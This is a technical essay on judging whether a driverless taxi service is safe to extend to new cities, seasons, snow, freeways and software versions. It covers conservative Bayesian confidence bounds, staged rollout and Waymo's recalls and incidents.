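In the paper's example, ε is 1 in 10,000, p is 1 in 1,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. φ is set high because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. That is a reason to expect summer to be safer, but the 90% is not calculated from these percentages.

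The paper reports a confidence of 0.844 with 200 new scenarios alone and about 0.899 with 1,000 old scenarios added. It also reports that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

### An error in the published figures

The two confidence figures are too high for the constraints as printed. The following prior shows this:

| Probability | X_old | X_new |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
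| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 (never fails) | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

X_old is at most 1 in 10,000 in the first and third rows, whose probabilities add up to 80%. X_new is at most 1 in 10,000 in the first two rows, which also add up to 80%. X_new is no higher than X_old in every row except the third, and those rows add up to 90%. The prior therefore meets all three constraints.

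With 200 new scenarios and no old ones, it gives

0.8 × 0.9999^200 / (0.8 × 0.9999^200 + 0.2 × 0.999^200) = 0.827

With 1,000 old scenarios as well, the second row drops out, because a system that always fails could not have completed them. The result is

0.7 × 0.9999^1200 / (0.7 × 0.9999^1200 + 0.1 × 0.999^200 + 0.1 × 0.999^1200) = 0.847

A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the value any permitted prior gives, so 0.844 and 0.899 can't be right unless the calculation used a further assumption the paper doesn't state. The exchange rate doesn't fit these figures either, because by the worst-case formula for new scenarios alone, going from 0.844 to 0.899 would take about 550 more new scenarios, not 120.

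Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof and refer to earlier work, which includes the 2021 paper by Salako and colleagues. That paper gives a formula for these same constraints, for cases where φ is larger than θ and θ is more than a half:

C = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n) / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n + (φ − θ)(1 − p)^(m+n)]

This assumes that the old failure probability could be as low as zero, and it gives the same 0.847 as the prior in the table. By this formula, 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 163 new ones. The reported figure of 120 is therefore slightly cautious, although the confidence figures beside it are too optimistic.

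An evaluator can check such results without a new proof. The companion report *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (2021) represents all possible pairs of X_old and X_new as a square, which the constraints and the limit divide into regions. It proves that the worst prior needs only one point in each region, at or next to a particular corner. A standard optimisation program can then find how much probability to put at each point.

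### When a longer record lowers the confidence

The table shows a strange feature of the 2021 formula, using 200 new scenarios and a growing number of old ones. The last column gives the number of new scenarios that would have the same effect on confidence.

| Failure-free old scenarios | Minimum confidence | Worth in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.807 | −148 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 | 163 |
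| 2,200 | 0.858 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | −489 |

The first old success lowers the confidence because it rules out the second row of the prior, in which the old system always failed and the new one was good. About 380 old scenarios are needed to make up for this drop. The benefit peaks at around 2,200 scenarios and then shrinks, and beyond about 5,600 the operator would be better off with no old record. The paper of August 2026 instead describes the confidence as levelling off.

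The decline comes from the third row, in which the system never fails in the old conditions but fails slightly more often than the limit allows in the new ones. A longer record without failures makes this row more likely relative to the first, in which the system fails occasionally. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief absurd, but the three constraints don't exclude it, so a worst-case method has to allow for it.

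*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the problem with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement", which requires the evaluator to be 90% sure that the new conditions are no worse, whatever the old failure probability turns out to be. With the other numbers unchanged, the minimum confidence then approaches 0.915 as the old record grows, and even an endless record counts for no more than about 900 new scenarios. The paper derives only this limit, so it does not show how much of the benefit 1,000 old scenarios would bring.

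The stronger assumption is plausible for the safety monitor, since adding a monitor should help whether the original system was good or bad, but it is less plausible for the change of season. If the taxi is almost perfect in winter, its few remaining weaknesses are more likely to involve things that winter lacks, such as crowds of cyclists or children playing in the street. An evaluator who began 90% sure that the taxi would do no worse in summer than in winter might reasonably be less sure after a flawless winter.

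The same mathematics applies to a new city. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and an evaluator who was 90% sure beforehand that it was 100 times safer than human drivers there. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in a second city takes no further driving if the evaluator is certain that the second city is no worse. It takes 19 million miles if the evaluator is 99% sure of this, and around 170 million if the evaluator is 80% sure. The last figure is more than twice what the first city needed, because the 90% belief applied only to the first city. The evaluator could avoid this with separate evidence about how the car performs in the second city, such as tests in a simulator that reproduces its streets.

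### If the new conditions are harder

The method suits the move from winter to summer, but operators more often extend a system from easier conditions to harder ones. The taxi service wants to go from dry weather and rain to snow, and no evaluator would be 90% sure that snow is no worse than the conditions it already drives in.

The old record stops helping when the evaluator is less confident in "no worse". If φ is anywhere between 20% and 80% and the other numbers stay the same, 1,000 old scenarios and 200 new ones give a minimum confidence of 0.765, compared with 0.827 for the 200 new ones alone. The operator could ask the evaluator to ignore the old record, but the evaluator would then also have to defend the belief that performance on dry roads is unrelated to performance in snow. Even the 80% belief that the system fails at most once in 10,000 snowy scenarios needs evidence from driving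 in snow.

The old record can still support a claim about the whole winter, because the taxi will also drive on dry and rainy days. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for a system that meets the same types of situation in service as in testing, but in different proportions. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the scenarios in service and the system has completed nᵢ test scenarios of that type without a failure, its overall failure probability is, with 95% confidence, at most about

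3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

The largest value matters because, in the worst case, all the failures occur in the type of situation that is common in service but has had little testing. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Only six of those tests, or 0.2%, cover the rarest type of situation. If that type's share in service rises to 10.2%, the bound becomes 40 in 1,000. With 300 more tests of that type, the bound would be 2.2 in 1,000.

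Suppose the taxi has completed 2,400 dry and 600 rainy scenarios without a failure, and that winter consists of 50% dry, 20% rainy and 30% snowy scenarios. The values of pᵢ/nᵢ are 0.5/2,400 for dry scenarios and 0.2/600 for rainy ones. If the taxi also completes 900 snowy scenarios without a failure, the value for snow is 0.3/900, the same as for rain. The failure probability in winter is then below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the operator needs 900 new scenarios instead of 3,000.

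This works only if the software is unchanged and the failure rates on dry and rainy days are the same in winter as before. It also bounds only the average failure rate across conditions. For snow alone, 900 scenarios support a bound of 1 in 300. The readiness claim is about the new conditions, so to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in snow, the operator still needs about 3,000 snow scenarios, or 1,730 if it can justify an 80% belief like the one above.

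### If the software has changed

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the system does not change and leave software updates to future work. An operator that extends driving to snow will usually retrain the model, and the earlier driving record then comes from a different system.

Zhao and colleagues use the same equations for a new version as for a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. This confidence is hard to justify after retraining. The argument for an added monitor doesn't apply, because retraining can introduce failures that the old version never had. The best available basis for φ is probably the developer's history. If 3 of its last 30 retrained versions did worse than their predecessors on the same tests, a φ of about 90% might be defensible, provided the tests were large enough to detect a small decline. A release test of 1,000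 scenarios is too small to show whether failures have risen from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

Earlier driving can also count as evidence about the developer instead of the model. If nine of the developer's ten earlier versions met the target in service, that is some support for θ, the belief that the next one will meet it too. Littlewood and colleagues caution that such arguments only work if the systems are suitably similar, which is often hard to show for software. A version trained on snow for the first time is less like its predecessors than one trained on more recordings of the same streets.

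If a separate safety monitor stays the same while developers retrain the driving model, the monitor's record is still useful as evidence to some extent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple monitor might keep the car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a retrained model makes different mistakes, and the monitor may be worse at catching those. A monitor that reliably stopped the taxi from driving too close to parked cars may never have been tested with a model that brakes too late on ice.

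When none of these arguments is available, the operator has to count from zero for the new version, in both the old and new conditions. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, that means 3,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions and 3,000 in snow. This is feasible in a simulator or on a test track, though the reliability of the result depends on how realistic the simulated snow is.

### If something has failed

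The calculations above assume no failures. In the ordinary calculation, a single failure raises the number of scenarios required from about 3,000 to about 4,740, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. The operator has to fix the number of scenarios in advance. If it keeps adding scenarios after each failure until the system passes, an unsafe system has more than a 5% chance of passing at some point.

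A death raises the required mileage more under conservative Bayesian inference. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one death on its record needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. Their evaluator started out 90% sure that the car was very safe, without saying how safe. The worst-case prior therefore assumes that a death is almost impossible if the car is safe, so a death makes it much more likely that the car is unsafe.

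No published version of the old-and-new method allows for failures. Salako and colleagues explain that in safety-critical work engineers usually fix the fault and restart the assessment, and they warn that even this can be too optimistic. An evaluator who was 80% sure that the system was very safe before it failed should reconsider that figure, even if the fault is gone. For a learned system, the fix is often further training, which also raises the problem of changed software.

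The log also needs to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They found that if the log does not distinguish these types, even a calculation designed to be conservative can produce dangerously optimistic results. To tell whether an intervention was needless, someone has to work out from the sensor data what would have happened if the car had continued. The taxi operator should therefore keep the recordings from its present streets, or it may be unable to use that part of its record when it applies to operate in snow.

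## Deciding on release and extending in stages

Some of the risk in the new conditions is still unknown after tests and calculations, and only driving there will reveal it. Operators therefore extend a service in stages. Each stage adds mileage, people or difficult situations, and after any stage the operator can stop or return to an earlier one.

### From mapping to open service

The table shows the usual order of stages. Its reasons for stopping are suggestions, because Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, does not publish its own limits.

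| Stage | What it can reveal | Reasons not to go on | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff map streets and record data | Unfamiliar signs, layouts and habits | Common situations that the ODD does not describe | Nobody beyond the risks of ordinary traffic |
| The system drives with a safety driver | Wrong manoeuvres, missed objects, hesitation | Takeovers without which the car would have crashed | Other road users, if the safety driver reacts too late |
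| Driverless trips for staff | Whether safe stops, remote help and recovery work | Stranded cars, wrong advice from remote staff | Everyone on the street, with staff as passengers |
| Driverless trips for invited customers | Busy hours, awkward pick-ups, less frequent errors | More incidents than the tests predicted | The first customers as well |
| Open service in a larger area | Rare events, seasons, festivals | A new kind of serious failure | The whole city |

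A safety driver can take over before a failure becomes visible, so developers simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. The third stage is the biggest step for people outside the car. Limiting rides to staff protects customers, but pedestrians already encounter the same driverless car as in the later stages.

The staff stage is also too short to measure injuries. Suppose 50 taxis each drive 100 miles a day for 60 days, a total of 300,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 3.9 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it serves. A system no safer than those drivers would average 1.2 such crashes over 300,000 miles, with a 31% chance of none. Staff trips can therefore reveal that the taxis stall every thousand miles, but not that they injure people at twice the acceptable rate.

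Alphabet's Waymo follows roughly this order. It spent several months in Denver mapping roads, training the system and building local teams, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. In San Diego it had been driving with safety drivers since early 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego*, 2026). In July it announced driverless trips for employees in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo began gradually admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September.

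Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver was not among the cities opened that day. In Dallas and Houston, the stage for invited customers had lasted about six months. Waymo may have shortened this stage because it had learned enough from earlier cities, or because it wanted to grow faster. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what results the company required.

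### Twelve criteria and no published pass marks

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) list twelve criteria that Waymo examines before a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company applies the same analysis to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates.

Some of the criteria concern the engineering process. Have engineers analysed the hazards, dealt with security weaknesses, verified each requirement and resolved the known bugs? Others predict how the car will drive:

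- how well it avoids collisions that other road users provoke, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver
- how many collisions it will have per million miles at each level of severity
- how often it will stop improperly or become stranded
- how well it obeys traffic law
- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it copes with situations likely to cause severe injury

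The last criterion is monitoring after release, with the power to suspend the service. Specialists report on each criterion to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board approves both the targets and the release.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Managers judge the results on all the criteria together, without a formula, and a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. An outside evaluator can use the list to decide which evidence to request, but not to judge whether a given release deserved to pass.

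The board also decides how to release the new software. It can leave a condition such as dense fog out of the ODD, roll the software out gradually across the fleet, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where the conditions are less certain. For example, if the taxi operator thinks the rate of serious incidents in its second city could be as high as 10 per million kilometres, and accepts at most 0.5 expected incidents in the first stage, it can cap that stage at 50,000 kilometres. The cap limits the total harm but doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who encounters one of the taxis.

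### Denver before snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), published that October, sets out four steps for adding snow:

1. Understand the conditions. Waymo distinguishes falling snow, slush, tyre tracks, ploughed roads and ice, and had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
2. Design a general solution. The system combines cameras, radar and lidar, heats and cleans its sensors, and slows down when it detects less grip.
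3. Validate it on public roads, on closed courses where the car can lose traction safely, and in simulation.
4. Expand the service, with guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions.

These steps are sensible, but the description doesn't include criteria for passing them. Tens of thousands of miles are enough to collect many examples of snow, but far too few to measure how often rare crashes happen in it.

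Waymo then introduced the new city and the new weather separately. Its Denver service opened in September 2026, and in late November the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This order helps an evaluator tell which problems come from snow, because by the time driverless cars carry passengers in it, they will have driven the same streets without it for months.

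The taxi operator could copy this by starting service in its second city in spring. It would then have to suspend service whenever snow settled on the roads, and good summer results would provide little evidence about whether it could operate safely in those conditions.

### Freeways and closed lanes

In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, at first to only some customers. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software director quoted in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, says that collisions are more severe at the higher speeds of freeways, and that construction and police activity can also be different there.

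Those situations caused trouble in spring 2026, when Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and changed the software. It announced its return to freeways on 30 July, with changes to routing and "advanced scene recognition", as quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

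Fourteen weeks later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. The company is continuing freeway tests with safety drivers, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

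Earlier tests might have found the problem. Waymo's engineers knew before launch that construction would be different, so they had reason to test it thoroughly. The company has also said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*), but handling most of those zones evidently did not ensure that the cars could handle closed freeway ramps. A paired test could compare the same ramp open and closed, then vary the signs, cones and trucks one at a time.

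The July version's failure is harder to explain. Perhaps the tests of the repair resembled the spring incidents too closely. An evaluator can guard against this by having a separate team design new closures that the developers don't see until the repair is finished.

### School buses and a change in the software

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while children could still be crossing.

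This was a failure of retention. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, traces it to a software release of 20 August. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the road.

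Waymo installed this release on most of its fleet in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then decided in December to issue a formal recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Rerunning old school bus scenarios on the August release might have exposed the fault, but only in closed loop and only if the test continued after the car had stopped. A test that ended at the first stop would have counted as a success. The gradual rollout didn't catch the fault because the first known case came after most of the fleet had the new software. Similarly, the taxi operator may not discover that the snow-trained system handles a junction badly until thousands of cars have passed through it.

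The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five further incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A case from 12 January 2026 shows a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

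Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed that error. If remote staff can change what a car does, an evaluator has to test them too, using the images they would receive and the time they would have. Someone who has never worked in snow may misjudge whether a white shape at the roadside is a snowbank or a buried car.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, and the flood swept it into a creek. The recall, documented in *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles.

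As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the ODD on the day of the accident by excluding further conditions in which a car was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This can work only if the company knows where and when floods will occur. A month later, cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in six cities, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes.

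Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars stopped in flooded streets and blocking junctions during heavy rain in November 2026. A system that avoids deep water by stopping may still block an ambulance. Waymo paused the service that day, and again the following week before another storm.

It seems developers could have found the April fault before release by having an unoccupied car approach water of increasing depth at different speeds on a closed course. The system detected the hazard, so it would have passed a perception test, and only a test of the whole car would have shown the wrong response. Low-speed tests might not have been enough, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads.

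### Crash rates adjusted to each city

Once a service has driven enough miles, evaluators can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison has to be local, because some cities are much more dangerous than others. Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the counties it serves, leaves out freeways and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. It weights the districts of each city by how much Waymo's cars drive in them. The table shows crashes that caused any injury, whoever was at fault, per million miles up to March 2026.

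| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |

Waymo's own rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Atlanta has the highest Waymo rate and the second-largest percentage improvement on human drivers. Most of the difference in improvement between Atlanta and Phoenix comes from how dangerous the streets are, so an evaluator who looked only at the percentages might wrongly conclude that the system drives better in Atlanta. When evaluating an extension, it helps to see both the system's own rate and its improvement on human drivers.

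Small samples can also mislead. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction. At a rate of 0.23 per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, with a 29% chance of none. The overall reduction in serious injuries, 94% over 220.6 million miles, is much stronger evidence, but most of those miles come from three cities.

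*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It excludes duplicate reports and minor scrapes, leaving the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

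The San Francisco figures of 35% and 90% differ because they measure different things. IIHS counted all reportable crashes in an earlier period, while Waymo counted injuries and adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. Across all of Waymo's cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. This agreement is fairly convincing evidence of an overall safety benefit on ordinary city streets.

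Waymo's crash record provides little evidence about the safety of the extensions. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the company notes that its cities had no significant snowfall, so neither the human nor the driverless data covers driving in those conditions. Crash counts also missed the school bus fault because it led to no collisions, so a service can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children.

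### Other ways to expand

Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, started on highways, whereas Waymo added them years after it began on city streets. In November 2026, while Waymo was taking its cars off freeways, Aurora planned to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and have 30,000 on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). An operator can extend a highway service route by route, and highways have fewer pedestrians and junctions. But Waymo's trouble with closures shows that work zones and police stops still need their own tests, and a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a taxi.

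Tesla built its taxi service on driving software that it also sells to car owners, who must supervise it. The company therefore has recordings from many places before it opens a taxi service there, but it relies on customers to do the work of trained safety drivers. IIHS warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Tesla was offering driverless rides in several cities, including Austin, Dallas and Miami.

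Outsiders can't yet say which approach is safer. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate.

### A driving test that outsiders can repeat

A regulator could give every system the same examination, and repeat it for each new domain, instead of relying on each company's own tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose an examination that requires no access to the software and has two parts, a Driver Licensing Test for known situations and a Driving Intelligence Test for unforeseen ones.

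The Driver Licensing Test has 14 urban scenarios, such as following a car, obeying a traffic signal and reacting when another car cuts in. Together they represent 71.5% of the types of crash that occur on city streets. For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and described each by the distance between the two cars and their difference in speed. They then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake, and compared this with human braking:

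- Low risk: between 10% and 80% of the recorded drivers braked at least that hard.
- Medium risk: between 1% and 10% did.
- High risk: fewer than 1% did.

The test leaves out trivial cases and cases that require harder braking than any human driver showed. It takes cases from all three risk levels, with more from the high-risk level, and runs each case three times. The system fails the whole test if it has a collision in any run.

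Liu and colleagues ran this test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an openly available driving system, which failed overall. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, but 8 according to the introduction. A Tesla Model 3 passed the two scenarios tried on a test track. This shows that the method works with a real car, but it is little evidence of how the Tesla would do on the other twelve.

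The Driving Intelligence Test puts the system into continuous simulated traffic and makes dangerous behaviour more common than it is in reality. The researchers then reweight the results, so a crash from a cut-in that they made 100 times as common counts as a hundredth of a crash. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts during the test, and its developers then fixed the problem.

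To use the licensing test for snow, examiners would have to recalibrate its risk levels from winter recordings, because cars can't brake as hard on packed snow. A second city might also need new scenarios, such as a passenger stepping off a tram.

A system that passes could still have faults the test misses. The 14 scenarios omit 28.5% of crash types, and a test based on crashes would probably not have exposed the school bus fault. Developers could also train for a fixed list, so examiners should keep the exact cases secret and change them between tests. The test still looks useful as a minimum requirement, particularly because an outsider can run it in the same way on competing systems.

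### Recognising the edge of the ODD

A car that is safe only inside its ODD has to notice when it is about to leave it. The monitoring software compares measurements with the ODD's limits and acts when they come too close:

1. It collects the car's position, the time, the weather, the state of the road and any faults in the sensors. Some values come from outside the car, such as flood warnings.
2. It compares them with the limits, leaving a margin for measurement errors and for the time it takes to stop.
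3. It restricts the car's behaviour, reroutes it or brings it to a safe stop.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a system for traffic jams. Outside its permitted conditions, the system must not switch on or, if already on, must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond in time, it makes a controlled stop in its lane. Driverless taxis have no driver to take over. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) states that its cars are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as by pulling over in a safe place, when they meet conditions outside their operating limits.

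Geographic limits are easy to check because a car can locate itself to within a few centimetres or metres. Road grip is much harder to check because the car may detect low grip only after it has begun to slip. Waymo therefore lets its cars share weather observations, so one car that detects ice can alert the others.

A good monitor can replace evidence that the taxis drive well in snow, but only if it misses very little of it. In the earlier example of the winter mix, 30% of scenarios had snow, and dry and rainy driving together contributed 1.5 failures per 100,000 scenarios. If the system fails in 100 of 100,000 snowy scenarios and the monitor misses 5% of the snow, the missed cases add

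0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5

failures per 100,000 planned scenarios, which doubles the total. The true figure could be higher, because thin ice that a monitor overlooks may also be what the driving system handles worst.

Monitoring can't replace testing how the car responds. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and drove in anyway. Monitoring also can't help with faults inside the ODD, such as those involving school buses, or with conditions that nobody thought to list. Where the car stops needs testing too, since a stop that is harmless on a side street may be dangerous on a freeway.

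### Permission to enlarge an approved ODD

California requires two approvals to expand a paid automated taxi service. The DMV approves the ODD in which a company may deploy its cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services. The DMV allowed Waymo to add San Diego, Sacramento and other areas on 21 November 2025. Because the extension materially affected Waymo's passenger safety plan, the company had to send the CPUC an updated one, which it did in January 2026. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reported the CPUC's approval in August.

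The approved ODD includes all speed limits, freeways, rural roads, all rain and fog, and every hour of the day. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Within these limits, Waymo decides when to operate, and it promises to validate its system in each new area before driverless trips begin there. When it suspends the service for heavy rain, it is following its own narrower limits. An evaluator could therefore learn little from the approval alone about where the cars are ready to drive.

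The authorities can also withdraw permission to operate in certain conditions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work before it can return to freeways, including evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is more specific than the general demand for a safety plan, and it would have been a useful requirement for the first freeway rides. In April 2026, California adopted a comprehensive revision of its rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents as strengthening safety requirements and enforcement.

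In the EU, where new locations require a change to the approval, the required level of safety also depends on the ODD. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares the EU rules with the older UN Regulation 157 on automated driving. Both measure a system against human drivers, but only the EU rules tie the acceptance criteria to the system's ODD. For an extension to snow, the EU wording supports a comparison with people driving in snow. Under the UN wording, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about which human drivers to use. The newer global regulation's standard of a competent human driver similarly leaves open how well such a driver copes with ice.

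Two safety standards can help an operator organise its evidence. UL 4600 covers the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Liu and colleagues criticise such standards for focusing on the vehicle and paying too little attention to its effect on surrounding traffic. A safety case is still a good starting point for an extension, because the taxi operator can link its claims to the ODD, as Fraunhofer IESE proposes doing for hazard analyses. Before the first driverless trip in snow, an authority could then ask for new evidence on every claim that assumes bare asphalt.
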